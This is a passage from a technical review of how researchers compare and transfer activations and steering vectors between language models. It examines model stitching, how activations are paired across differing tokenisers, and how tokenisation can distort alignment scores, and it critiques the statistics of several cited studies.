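Before these studies, researchers had reported in 2025 that linear maps could carry steering vectors between language models, including from smaller to larger models. One way to do this is model stitching, which runs an input through the early layers of one model, maps the resulting activation, and passes the result through the later layers of another.

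The way researchers fit a stitch affects what its success means. A map fitted to reproduce the receiving model's activations has to get the arrangement of the points approximately right. If researchers instead train the map to make the combined model give correct answers, it needs to preserve only what those answers depend on. If the task is only to tell weekends from weekdays, such a map could send Saturday and Sunday to one point and the other five days to another. The combined model would be perfectly accurate, even though the map had destroyed the ring of days.

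In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues transferred steering vectors in both directions between Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, two sizes of the same Google model. In tests that steered the output language, the transfer almost completely failed for some languages. In the Bulgarian–English test, the 2B model's own steering vector worked 31% of the time, compared with 1% for the one transferred from the 9B model. In the Czech–English test, the figures were 42% and 2%.

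Transfer tended to be better for languages that are more common in a large sample of web text. This may be because the map is poorly fitted along directions that its training text rarely activates, just as a rotation is undetermined outside the span of the items used to fit it. Which model is the source may matter too. Activations have 3,584 coordinates in the 9B model and 2,304 in the 2B model, so any linear map from the larger model to the smaller one must discard at least 1,280 dimensions, along with any part of a language's direction that lies in them. A map from the smaller model to the larger one doesn't have to discard anything.

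Zhou and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which they stitched two single-language models into a bilingual system that came close to one trained on both languages. They leave a systematic test to future work.

### Weak and failed transfers

In *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, Agarwal (2026) tested the transfer of steering vectors across all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Transferred vectors had the intended effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the models' own vectors and a baseline of 65.7%. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises these results.

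The transferred vectors' advantage over the models' own vectors was not statistically significant (p = 0.14, with only five models), and a real advantage would be surprising. The models' own vectors were only 2.3 percentage points above the baseline, so there was little steering effect to transfer.

Each pair's reported rate comes from its most successful steering strength, and selecting the best result can create an apparent effect by chance. Suppose steering did nothing, and each rate came from 100 independent prompts with a true success rate of 65.7%. The highest of four independent rates would then exceed the true rate by about 5 percentage points on average, which is close to the gap between the transferred vectors and the baseline. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another would avoid this bias.

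Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained small neural networks, the most flexible kind of map, on the middle layers of four models. He tested the same maps for retrieval and for their effect on generated text. The retrieval test used 20 held-out questions, so guessing would be right 5% of the time.

The retrieval test succeeded for three pairs. To test the effect on text, he inserted the mapped activation for a question into the receiving model at the end of the prompt "Answer:" and let the model generate up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the text, converted back into an activation, was closer to the original question than to any of the other 19 questions. In the control trials, he inserted the mapped activation for a different question.

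| Source and receiving model | Retrieval | Effect on text | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

The one positive result, 7 successes in 30 trials, is fragile. Its p-value of 0.047, after correction for multiple tests, was calculated as if the trials were independent, but ten questions were each asked three times. The seven successes could therefore come from as few as three questions. If they did, a test that counted each question once would give a p-value of 0.25.

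The successful texts were usually related to the question without answering it. After receiving the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle, and a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the activation measurably affected the receiving model, but does not conclude that its meaning transferred.

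The failures with Mistral-7B are also hard to interpret, because Cárdenas Piepereit didn't insert Mistral's own activation for a question, which would have provided a ceiling like the one in the capital-city test. Either the map or the method of insertion could therefore have caused the failures. He replaced the activation at one position after one layer, whereas Zhou and colleagues replaced it in every layer from the starting point onwards, because later computation tends to suppress a patch at a single layer. He also lists differences in model size, instruction tuning and numerical precision as possible causes.

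Of the four models, only FLAN-T5 has activations that can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. In the middle layers, its Procrustes score with Qwen2-0.5B was only 0.11 to 0.12, which fits the failed retrieval. But the same two models scored 0.95 with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this gap to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. The small number of concepts probably also contributed, because he compared at most 48 words in spaces with at least 768 dimensions, where 48 pairs of unrelated random vectors would have a Procrustes similarity of about 0.98.

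## How are activations paired when two models split text differently?

Suppose a sentence contains the year "1989". One model's tokeniser keeps the year whole, while another's splits it into "198" and "9". The first model then has one activation for the year and the second has two. Fitting a map between the models requires matched pairs, so we have to choose which activations to match.

### Which activation stands for the year?

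Call the first model's activation a, and the second model's activations p (at "198") and q (at "9"). There are at least five options:

| Pair a with | What this assumes |
|---|---|
| p | The last digit doesn't matter |
| q | Attention has carried "198" forward to the position of "9" |
| The average of p and q | Both positions hold part of the year, and they deserve equal weight |
| The ordered pair (p, q) | No single vector is enough |
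| Nothing (drop the year) | The remaining words are representative |

The first option is the easiest to reject. Most language models process text from left to right, so p can't depend on the digit that follows. If the preceding text is the same, p is the same vector for 1981 and 1989, and a map fitted on such pairs would have to send several years to one point.

Using q avoids this, but only after the first few layers. The starting vector for "9" is the same in "1989" and "1979", so attention has to bring in the earlier digits before q can represent the year.

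Averaging p and q changes the shape that the points form. Two years in the 1980s have the same p and differ only in q, so the distance between their averages is half the distance between their q's. Distances between decades usually shrink less, because the first piece differs too. Two researchers could therefore get different Procrustes similarities from the same two models if one used q and the other used the average.

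### Matching stretches of text

Before choosing an activation, we need to know which tokens cover the same text. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, do this with a procedure that walks through both token sequences at once:

1. Compare the next token in each model. If the two tokens decode to the same text, pair their activations and move on.
2. If they don't, add a token to whichever side has the shorter text, and compare again.
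3. Once the two windows match, pair the activations at their last tokens and continue from there.

For the year, "1989" doesn't match "198", so the second window grows to include "9". The windows now match, and the procedure pairs a with q. Jiralerspong and Bricken present it as a hope, rather than a result, that the last token captures the whole window.

The procedure completely aligned 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 of 1,000 for GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3-8B model retrained by DeepSeek. Most of the 17 failures were chats containing special characters, such as curly quotation marks, emoji or box-drawing characters.

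*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the procedure to four models at once, to learn one dictionary of features for all of them. This version ignores differences in case and spacing, and stops processing a passage if any window exceeds 16 tokens. Of 4.0 million windows of English educational web text, 93.0% contained a single token in every model. The average window had between 1.05 and 1.08 tokens, depending on the model.

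Only nine of about 11,500 passages failed to align fully. Seven of these contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text in which some tokenisers had split individual characters into bytes. An incomplete character can't match anything, so the windows kept growing until they reached the limit. The other two contained 17-digit document identifiers, which can't fit because Qwen3 and Gemma give every digit its own token. (In those models, "1989" takes four tokens.)

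Jiralerspong and Bricken's 99% success rate is a share of whole texts, while the 93.0% is a share of windows. A high rate for whole texts is almost guaranteed. Both tokenisers encode the same text, so the windows must match by its end unless decoding alters a character or a limit stops the search. Window length is more informative because it shows how often the choice between q and the average arises.

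If all four tokenisers split "herbivore" at the same places, each piece closes its own window, so 93.0% is not the share of *words* that are single tokens. In such cases the procedure pairs pieces of words, which is fine for learning general features but less useful for comparing a concept that only the whole word expresses.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, divide the text in nearly the same way but use a different activation. They treat the text as a string of bytes and keep only the token boundaries that both models share. Both models have boundaries before and after "1989", but the second has an extra one after "198", which they discard. They then average the activations of the tokens in each remaining span, so a is paired with the average of p and q.

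Averaging activations over tokens can understate the match between individual neurons in different models that respond to the same text. Suppose a neuron in each model has an activation of 1 on a token that completes a year and 0 otherwise. If the first model reads "1989" as one token and the second splits it into "198" and "9", the first neuron's value is 1 but the second's is the average of 0 and 1, so a perfect match looks imperfect. Using only the last token would fix this case, but it would miss a neuron that responds to "198" and not to "9".

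As a check, Dravid and colleagues scrambled the text positions in one model before matching its neurons to the other's. The number of matches fell to between about 20 and 100 and no longer grew steadily with model size. The matches therefore depend on pairing the right stretches of text, but this check doesn't test whether averaging is the best way to represent each stretch.

Adding more models can lengthen the stretches of text but never shorten them, because a boundary is kept only if every tokeniser has it. Ognev and colleagues add a fifth model without changing the existing pairs. They store each window's position in the original text, fit the new model's tokens to those windows, and skip any windows the new model can't cover.

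### What a single-token filter removes

We can avoid the choice between p, q and their average by keeping only words that every tokeniser leaves whole. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* does this for its main tests. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 (33%) passed this filter for all five tokenisers the paper covers.

Tokenisation accounts for only part of that loss. The filter also required words to be lower-case, alphabetic, longer than three letters and listed in WordNet, a large dictionary of word meanings, and it excluded very common words such as "with". It removed names, numbers, most grammatical words and short nouns like "dog", as well as words that at least one tokeniser splits. "Monday" failed because of its capital letter, even though it is a single token in many models.

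The share of words that survives also depends on whether one counts dictionary entries or words in running text. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for most language models, single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual version of WordNet. Rare words count as much as common ones in a dictionary, but running text consists mostly of common words, which tokenisers tend to keep whole. A filter that keeps only single-token words can therefore remove nearly all of the vocabulary and still leave most of a text intact.

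A comparison limited to single tokens leaves out some concepts entirely. Valois and colleagues give the example of vegetarianism, whose words ("vegetarian", "meatless", "herbivore") all take several tokens.

Token splitting is especially likely to rule out translation pairs because both words need a vector. Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, trained a small French model and fitted a rotation from its starting vectors to those of GPT-2. They had a list of 715 French–English pairs, made by inflecting 73 dictionary entries. But a starting vector belongs to a token, so a word that either tokeniser splits has no vector of its own unless one averages the vectors of its pieces.

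Their results suggest that far fewer than 715 pairs were usable. They report a 3.8% chance of translating a word correctly by random guessing, which implies 26 test pairs. Their scores for a second English model (25.0%, 52.1% and 66.7%) fit a test set of 48. If each test used a fifth of the usable pairs, there were between about 130 and 240 usable pairs. The rarer inflected forms probably dropped out first, because tokenisers are more likely to have a single token for a frequent form.

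Losing pairs also makes the test easier, because there are fewer candidates to choose from. The rotation found the right English word 68.8% of the time on average, but with 26 candidates, a random guess would be right one time in 26. A fifth of the full list would have given 143 candidates.

### Averaging over words and sentences

Another way to keep multi-token words is to average over a unit that doesn't depend on the tokeniser. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, the study of models that each learned one language, compares three versions of this:

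- **Word-aligned pooling** averages the pieces of each word. A separate tool, SimAlign, then links each word to its counterpart in the translated sentence.
- **Mean pooling** averages all the activations in a sentence.
- **Position-weighted pooling** does the same, but gives later tokens more weight. If the weight is proportional to position, the last of ten tokens counts for 18% of the average and the first for 2%.

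The third version suits models that read from left to right, because later activations can draw on more of the sentence. The choice makes a large difference to CKA in the final layer, averaged here over 36 pairs of languages and four sets of translated sentences:

| Pooling | CKA, correct pairs | CKA, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word-aligned | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Position-weighted | 0.76 | 0.18 |

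The models and sentences are the same in every row, so two studies could report CKAs of 0.36 and 0.76 just because they pooled activations differently. The gap remains after subtracting the shuffled scores, though even the word-aligned score is twelve times its shuffled value.

Part of the explanation may be that averaging removes detail that differs between the models. Suppose one coordinate of each word's activation is the sum of two parts. The first reflects the sentence's topic, has a variance of 1 and is the same in both languages. The second is specific to the word, has a variance of 9 and is uncorrelated between them. The correlation between matched words is then 0.1. If we average over 20 words, the topic part is unchanged but the variance of the word-specific part falls to 0.45, so the correlation rises to 0.69. The sentence averages match well, although the word-specific parts are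 still uncorrelated.

The word-aligned score could also be lower because SimAlign sometimes links the wrong words. Word order could lower it too, because final-layer activations help to predict the next token. An English model often has to predict a noun after "red", whereas in French the noun usually comes before "rouge".

The trends depend less on the pooling method than the scores do. Under all three kinds of pooling, CKA varied little from layer to layer and rose as training data increased from 5 MB to 1,000 MB per language. A study that uses one method throughout can therefore still usefully compare its own models.

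Tokenisation still matters when activations are averaged over a sentence. If the first model uses one token per word in a ten-word sentence, "1989" makes up 10% of the average. If the second model splits only the year, giving each digit its own token, the year supplies four of 13 activations, or 31%. Averaging the activations within each word first, then averaging across words, would give the year the same weight in both models.

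### How do models put a word together?

Whether to use a word's last piece, or the average or sum of its pieces, depends on how a model combines them internally. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested this with Procrustes alignment inside individual models in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*. They found 3,432 English words that are single tokens in six models and can also be built from two other tokens in each vocabulary, such as "limit" from "li" and "mit".

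In one experiment, each model received the whole word and, separately, each of its two pieces. The vectors for the pieces were then added, multiplied or combined by taking their absolute difference. A rotation was fitted on 2,745 words to map the combined vectors close to the whole-word vectors. For the other 687 words, the score was how often the whole-word vector nearest to the rotated vector was the right one.

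Addition worked best in every model, but how well it worked varied:

| Models | Match between the summed pieces and the whole word |
|---|---|
| Aya-expanse, Gemma 2 | High, including in later layers |
| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | High in early layers, lower in later ones |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Moderate for the starting vectors, then drops almost at once |

The same three groups appeared in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so the differences seem to come from the original training. The match was better for words with meaningful parts, such as "hotpot" or "prepared", than for simple words such as "dog".

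Reading the two pieces together improved the match in every model, and in the Llama models the match became high in the middle layers. For the Llama models, then, adding up the pieces is a poor substitute for the whole word if they are read in isolation, but works much better if they are read in context. The pairing methods above all take their activations from running text, where the pieces are read in context.

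This doesn't settle whether to use the last piece's activation or the sum. When a model reads "li" and then "mit", the activation at "mit" can already contain information about the whole word, so the activation at "li" might add little. Running the same test on the last piece alone would show how much it adds.

A piece read in isolation is also at or near the start of the text, where activations can be unusual. Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations up to ten times the median length in Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token, and excluded these outliers from their training. A similar effect could explain some of the improvement that Peng and colleagues attribute to context.

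The test has two further limits. With 2,745 training words and 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B, the rotation is undetermined in at least 1,351 directions, which could lower the scores. Also, the models normally process all these words as single tokens, so they have had little training in building "limit" from "li" and "mit". Words that a model normally splits have no whole-word vector to compare with.

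The sum of a word's pieces can still carry the word's meaning even when it matches poorly under rotation. Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on these sums to tell simple words from words with meaningful parts. The classifiers had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of over 80%, compared with about 56% for guessing. This score was close to the one for whole-word vectors, and the result held across layers in all six models, including the Llama layers where the rotation had failed.

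### Keeping the pieces in order

Sums and averages ignore the order of the tokens. Valois and colleagues point out that Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" ("half") into "mit" and "ad". Averaging the tokens' fixed vectors therefore gives both words the same vector.

The Frame Representation Hypothesis treats a word as the ordered set of its tokens' unembedding vectors. The set is called a frame if the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

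To compare two words with k₁ and k₂ tokens, Valois and colleagues take the first column of each, then the second, and so on until the shorter word runs out:

correlation = (a₁ᵀMb₁ + a₂ᵀMb₂ + …) / √(k₁k₂)

M is the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, so this is the inner product that Park and colleagues proposed. Every column has length 1 under it. For "admit" and "mitad", the formula compares "ad" with "mit" and "mit" with "ad". The result is the cosine between the two tokens, which will be close to 0 if they are unrelated, whereas averaging each word's token vectors would have given 1.

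Valois and colleagues call the matching distance a Procrustes distance, but they don't fit a rotation. Without one, the columns must already share coordinates, so the formula can't compare words from two separate models.

The number of tokens also affects the result. A one-token word and a two-token word can have a correlation of at most 1/√2, or about 0.71, even if they are synonyms. The position of a shared token matters too. If a tokeniser splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", comparing it with the word "happy" pairs "un" with "happy", so the two "happy" tokens are never compared.

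This scheme represents a concept as the column-by-column average of the frames for words that express it. It can therefore represent vegetarianism, which a single-token filter excludes. Valois and colleagues use these concept frames to guide text generation by choosing, from the model's most likely continuations, the one that best matches the concept. But unembedding vectors don't change with context, so the frame for "bank", unlike an activation, is the same whether the word means a riverbank or a financial institution.

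The main evidence that words behave as frames is that over 99% of the words tested, in several languages, had linearly independent token vectors. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a few different vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always independent. A word that repeats a token isn't a frame, because it contains the same vector twice, as "1989" does in a model that gives each digit its own token.

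## How does tokenisation distort learned maps and transfer results?

Tokenisation can make two models' representations of a concept look more or less similar than they are. If the models share a tokeniser, a map between them can score well just by matching tokens, word frequencies or sentence lengths. If their tokenisers differ, a finished word in one model may be paired with a fragment of a word in the other, and the map can score badly even though both models represent the concept alike.

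### When a map matches tokens instead of concepts

Suppose activations depended only on the token at each position, and two models gave every token an unrelated random vector in 4,096 dimensions. A text with 40,960 positions that uses 1,024 different tokens 40 times each would then give only 1,024 distinct pairs of vectors. The models' Procrustes similarity on this text would be about 0.94, the chance value for 1,024 inputs, whereas 40,960 distinct inputs would give 0.27.

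The score of 0.94 is not strong evidence of a shared shape, because it stays at about 0.94 after shuffling which token in one model is paired with which in the other, with all 40 occurrences of each token kept together. Shuffling individual positions lowers the score to about 0.13, but that is the wrong control because it also separates occurrences of the same token.

Ridge regression fits even better. With a small penalty, it can send 1,024 linearly independent vectors to almost any 1,024 targets, so it can act as a lookup table. Both the rotation and the ridge map fail on a new token, sending it in a direction unrelated to its counterpart. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal this failure, because they contain the tokens used to fit the maps.

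Subspace estimates can pick up word identity too. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activity in nine models for 407 words with several meanings. Two uses of the same word with different meanings, such as "bank", produced more similar activity than two synonyms. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of each concept direction's squared length comes from the word itself and 20% from its meaning, and that the components for different words and meanings are all perpendicular. The directions for the financial and riverside senses of "bank" then have a cosine of 0.8 and an overlap (squared cosine) of 0.64. The directions for "lender" and the financial sense of "bank" share only the meaning component, so their overlap is 0.04.

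Ait Hou and Hwa also divided the gap between same-word and same-meaning pairs by the full range of similarities. In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones. They argue that the models don't simply inherit the effect from the tokens' starting vectors, and their criterion was that the ratio in the layers should exceed the ratio for those vectors. The starting vectors' ratio was 0.71 to 0.88 across models, and GPT-2's later layers fall well below that. The results fit a simpler account, in which word identity enters with the token and fades as the layers add context.

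Testing on common words can also raise a score. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about the neighbours of common words than of rare ones. Their results suggest that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. Tokenisers tend to keep common words whole, so restricting a test to single-token words also favours words on which models agree more.

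A map can beat chance in sentence retrieval by matching length alone. If 1,000 sentences are spread evenly over 50 lengths, a map that preserved only length would narrow the candidates to 20 and find the right sentence 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With a shared tokeniser, both models receive the same number of tokens for each sentence, which makes length and each word's position easy to match.

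Token counts can sometimes reproduce a result that seems to need a language model. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares language models with brain recordings of people looking at scenes. Replacing the models' activations with counts of each token gave a closely matching map of which brain areas aligned.

### When a map compares words with fragments

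Suppose one model has a single token for each of the years 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1989, and arranges them in a square, with the decade along one axis and the last digit along the other. A second model splits each year into "197" or "198" followed by "8" or "9", and we pair the two models' activations at each year's last token, as Jiralerspong and Bricken do. In an early layer of the second model, attention may not yet have carried the decade to that position, in which case 1978 and 1988 share one point, and 1979 and 1989 share another.

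This affects the three analyses differently:

- The Procrustes similarity is 0.71, because a rotation can't collapse a square into two points.
- A ridge map from whole years to fragments fits perfectly, but the reverse map explains only half the variance.
- If one model read the years in both forms, so that we could compare directions, the subspace overlap would be 1. The fragments' line lies inside the years' plane, and only the containment scores of 1 and 0.5 reveal the missing dimension.

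A few layers later, once the information about the decade has arrived, the second model could have exactly the same square. A low score in early layers may therefore reflect when a model combines tokens into words, so we should compare several layers before concluding that the shapes differ.

In ordinary English text, splitting words into fragments probably distorts the overall map only slightly, since 93.0% of the windows that Ognev and colleagues matched held a single token in every model. If two models matched perfectly on those windows, and one model's activations were unrelated noise of the same size in the other 7%, their Procrustes similarity would be about 0.93 with enough data, and the fitted rotation would barely change. Ridge regression would shrink its predictions by about 7% but keep their directions. The map would be least accurate for the words that are split and for text in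 languages that have few tokens of their own.

*DEPART* (2026), a comparison of multilingual models, rejects Procrustes alignment because token-level pairing is ill-defined when tokenisations differ. It uses CKA on sentence averages instead. A Procrustes fit could use the same averages, so the objection applies only to token-level pairs.

### Do similar tokenisers make a map work better?

The closest thing to a direct test is correlational. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) fitted affine maps with a small ridge penalty between the final activations of two models, then used the receiving model's output layer to turn the mapped activations into text. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the text's quality, as judged by other language models, had a correlation of 0.90 with how often the two tokenisers produced the same token at the same position. Pairs that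 wrote good text had match rates of at least 0.67, and those that failed had rates of at most 0.24. Quality also had a correlation of 0.82 with vocabulary overlap.

The pairing rule could produce part of this relationship. Gorbett and Jana pair each token in the receiving model with the source token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, the next source token to end. If only the receiving model splits "1989", the source activation for the whole year is paired with both "198" and "9". A least-squares map sends it to the midpoint between the receiving model's activations for those two tokens. If those activations are perpendicular and equally long, the midpoint is 45° from each. The map also partly learns to predict another "9" after the year is complete.

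Generating text adds another difficulty, because the source model must repeatedly process text that the other model's output layer produced in different tokens. Single-letter answers largely avoid this. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70 correctly by itself and 68 through the output layer of Gemma3-270M, although Gorbett and Jana report match rates below 0.23 between Gemma and other families. A low match rate evidently doesn't prevent a linear map from transferring the answer, though distinguishing four letters is much easier than writing a paragraph.

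That match rate is also surprisingly low, given that one of the four models Ognev and colleagues aligned was a Gemma model. One explanation is that Gemma's tokeniser marks a preceding space with a different character from Llama's and Qwen's. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) strips such markers before comparing vocabularies and finds that tokeniser families often overlap by more than 60%. Another explanation is that when tokens are compared by position, one extra split early in a text causes mismatches through the rest of it. If either explains the low match rate, the correlation of 0.90 may mainly reflect the difference between pairs that include Gemma and pairs that don't.

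Gorbett and Jana also tested maps between earlier layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Maps at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the depth gave no correct answers, while maps at the end gave 70% correct answers in one direction and 58% in the other. They conclude that linear alignment exists only in the last one or two layers. But they decoded the mapped activations through the output layer, which is trained to decode final-layer activations. The natural control would have been to decode the receiving model's own middle-layer activations the same way, since those might also give no correct answers.

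They report that the middle-layer maps fit the training pairs to machine precision, which is probably also misleading. A map from about 4,000 coordinates can't fit 1.55 million pairs exactly unless the two models' activations are exactly linearly related. The tiny residual more likely measures how accurately the software solved the regression equations.

A shared tokeniser isn't enough for a map to work. Gorbett and Jana got poor text when they mapped models of 1 billion parameters or fewer to larger ones, even within a family. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a similar failure between Pythia models, which share a tokeniser. Without transferred activations, the receiving model's output contained the correct answer to 8.8% of 396 questions. Adding transferred activations to the model's own raised this to 9.3% at best, and the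 confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Replacing the model's own activations with transferred ones lowered it to 0.3%.

### Models that differ only in their tokenisers

In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models of about 1 billion parameters to isolate the tokeniser's effect. Twenty-three models learned one language, and 16 learned English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every vocabulary had about 64,000 tokens, but they built the tokenisers from 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokeniser that covers fewer languages has more tokens for each language, so it breaks text into fewer pieces.

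They scored alignment by sentence retrieval. A translation pair counted as aligned if each sentence had a higher cosine similarity to the other than to any wrong match. In layers 0 to 8, alignment generally rose as the partner language's share of the vocabulary grew. For English and German, the first layer to reach 90% was layer 13 with the 419-language tokeniser and layers 12, 11 and 10 with the others. Alignment for Chinese, however, fell when the tokeniser went from five languages to two.

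Better tokenisers also produced better language models, which could have explained the gain. Von Rad and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to 80 training checkpoints to estimate the effect of vocabulary allocation with model quality held constant. The coefficient fell from 0.33 to between 0.24 and 0.26, depending on the quality measure, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

This retrieval test uses no fitted map because one model processes both languages. That makes it closer to a matched cosine than to subspace overlap or Procrustes similarity. If the German activations in an early layer were a rotated copy of the English ones, retrieval could fail even though the two sets of activations had the same shape. Fitting a rotation at each layer, for each tokeniser, would show whether poor vocabulary allocation changes the shape or only the orientation.

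Splitting words into more pieces is a plausible cause of the weaker early alignment. When von Rad and colleagues applied the output layer to intermediate activations, correct answers to factual questions appeared in earlier layers with the five-language tokeniser than with the 419-language one. This fits the idea that models need extra layers to assemble words from more pieces, but the experiment doesn't test that directly.

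The benefit of learning a second language changed much less. They measured transfer as the percentage by which a bilingual model's loss on a language was lower than that of a model trained on that language alone, after both had read about 11 billion tokens of it. Negative numbers mean that the second language did harm:

| Languages the tokeniser covers | Transfer into partner language | Difference from average (95% interval) | Transfer into English | Difference from average (95% interval) |
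|---|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19 | +0.36 (−0.10 to 0.83) | −2.76 | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.26) |
| 20 | −0.69 | −0.14 (−0.60 to 0.33) | −3.08 | −0.44 (−0.82 to −0.06) |
| 5 | −0.68 | −0.13 (−0.59 to 0.34) | −2.43 | +0.21 (−0.17 to 0.58) |
| 2 | −0.65 | −0.10 (−0.57 to 0.37) | −2.29 | +0.35 (−0.03 to 0.73) |

Only one interval excludes zero, and the tokeniser with the worst alignment had the best transfer into the partner language. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that alignment can improve without improving transfer. Modest effects are still possible, because the intervals extend almost half a percentage point either side of each estimate, while the average transfer into the partner language is only −0.55. Each configuration also used only one random seed.

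Transfer in this sense doesn't involve moving a vector from one model to another, so we can't infer from this result whether a better tokeniser would help a steering vector still work after a rotation.

A third measurement did change with the tokeniser. Von Rad and colleagues switched off the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and measured how much this hurt recall of the same fact in a second language. They subtracted the damage from switching off neurons for a different fact, then divided by the corresponding damage from switching off the second language's own neurons. This ratio was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic with the 419-language tokeniser, and 0.56 and 0.33 with the two-language tokenisers. It hardly rose for Chinese. It rose for German partly because switching off German's own neurons did less damage, so a higher ratio doesn't always mean more damage across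 languages.

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models with the same architecture and training sources but different existing tokenisers. They measured how much accuracy each model lost when they altered simple questions with typos, missing accents, unusual characters and other changes that keep the meaning. The average loss ranged from 17% of the original accuracy for the TokenMonster tokeniser to 27% for Tekken.

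The difference between tokenisers was clearest with decorative Unicode letters. Thirteen models lost 51% to 61% of their accuracy, but the model with XGLM's tokeniser lost only 11%, because it converts the letters to plain ones first. Making models larger helped little. With the Llama-3.2 tokeniser, the average loss was 26% at 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 22% at 7 billion.

TokSuite measures models' answers, not their activations, but its 14 models form 91 pairs that could be used to test directly whether a rotation fitted between two models becomes less accurate on held-out concepts as their tokenisers diverge. However, Altıntaş and colleagues gave any token that appeared in several vocabularies the same starting vector in each model, so pairs that share more tokens also began training with more vectors in common. This could make tokeniser overlap look more important than it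 is for independently trained models.

### When translation changes the tokens too

Even within one model, a subspace that appears to encode language may partly encode tokenisation. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) compared activations for the same mathematics problem in eleven languages. For each pair of languages, they took the difference between the two activations at the final prompt token. Translation changes the wording and tokenisation along with the language, so they call these differences "language-associated variation".

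They built language subspaces in two ways, either from each language's average activation or from the differences between translations of the same problem. If U is an orthonormal basis for a subspace, the share of a translation difference that it captures is

‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

At the middle layers where capture was lowest, ten-dimensional subspaces built from language averages captured 24% to 46% of the variation on a separate set of school problems. Ordinary principal components, fitted without language labels, did about as well in some models, so a high share doesn't show that a subspace is specific to language. For R1-Distill-7B, the principal components captured 26.5%, compared with 24.0% for the language-average subspace.

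Removing the subspaces didn't remove information about the language either, since a classifier trained afterwards still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. The removal that most improved Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but it lowered the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language from 62.6% to 53.8%.

We could measure how much of a language subspace comes from tokenisation by giving the model the same English problem with its words split into tokens in two different ways. The language and wording stay the same, so any difference between the two activations comes from tokenisation. If the subspace captured nearly as large a share of these differences as it does of the differences between translations, it could not be specific to language.

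### Controls for tokenisation

No single control covers both kinds of error:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Hold out whole word stems | The map has memorised tokens or close relatives, such as "walk" and "walked" |
| Match words on frequency and token count | Common or short words explain the difference |
| Test on words that the two models split differently | The map works only for words that both models keep whole |
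| Fit a baseline map on token vectors alone | Activations from the layers add nothing to word identity |
| Compare same-tokeniser and different-tokeniser pairs | A shared tokeniser is necessary for a good score |

Matching sentences on token count controls for their length but not for which tokens they contain. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compares sentences written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Differences in token count barely correlated with how many internal features the two versions shared (r = 0.055, p = 0.188), which makes length an unlikely explanation for the similarity. Two versions with equal counts can still consist of entirely different tokens, so a match between scripts is hard to attribute to the models having read the same tokens.

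Words that only one model splits tend to be rarer, so a test on them needs a comparison group of equally rare words that both models keep whole. Splitting the same word differently inside one model avoids this problem. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) uses 50 random splits of each of 1,000 common words and measures how far each split moves the last token's activation, with activations scaled to length 1. A distance of 0.5 then corresponds to a cosine of 0.875 with the activation from the usual split. Because unusual splits are rare in training, this test probably overstates the effect of splits that occur in normal text.

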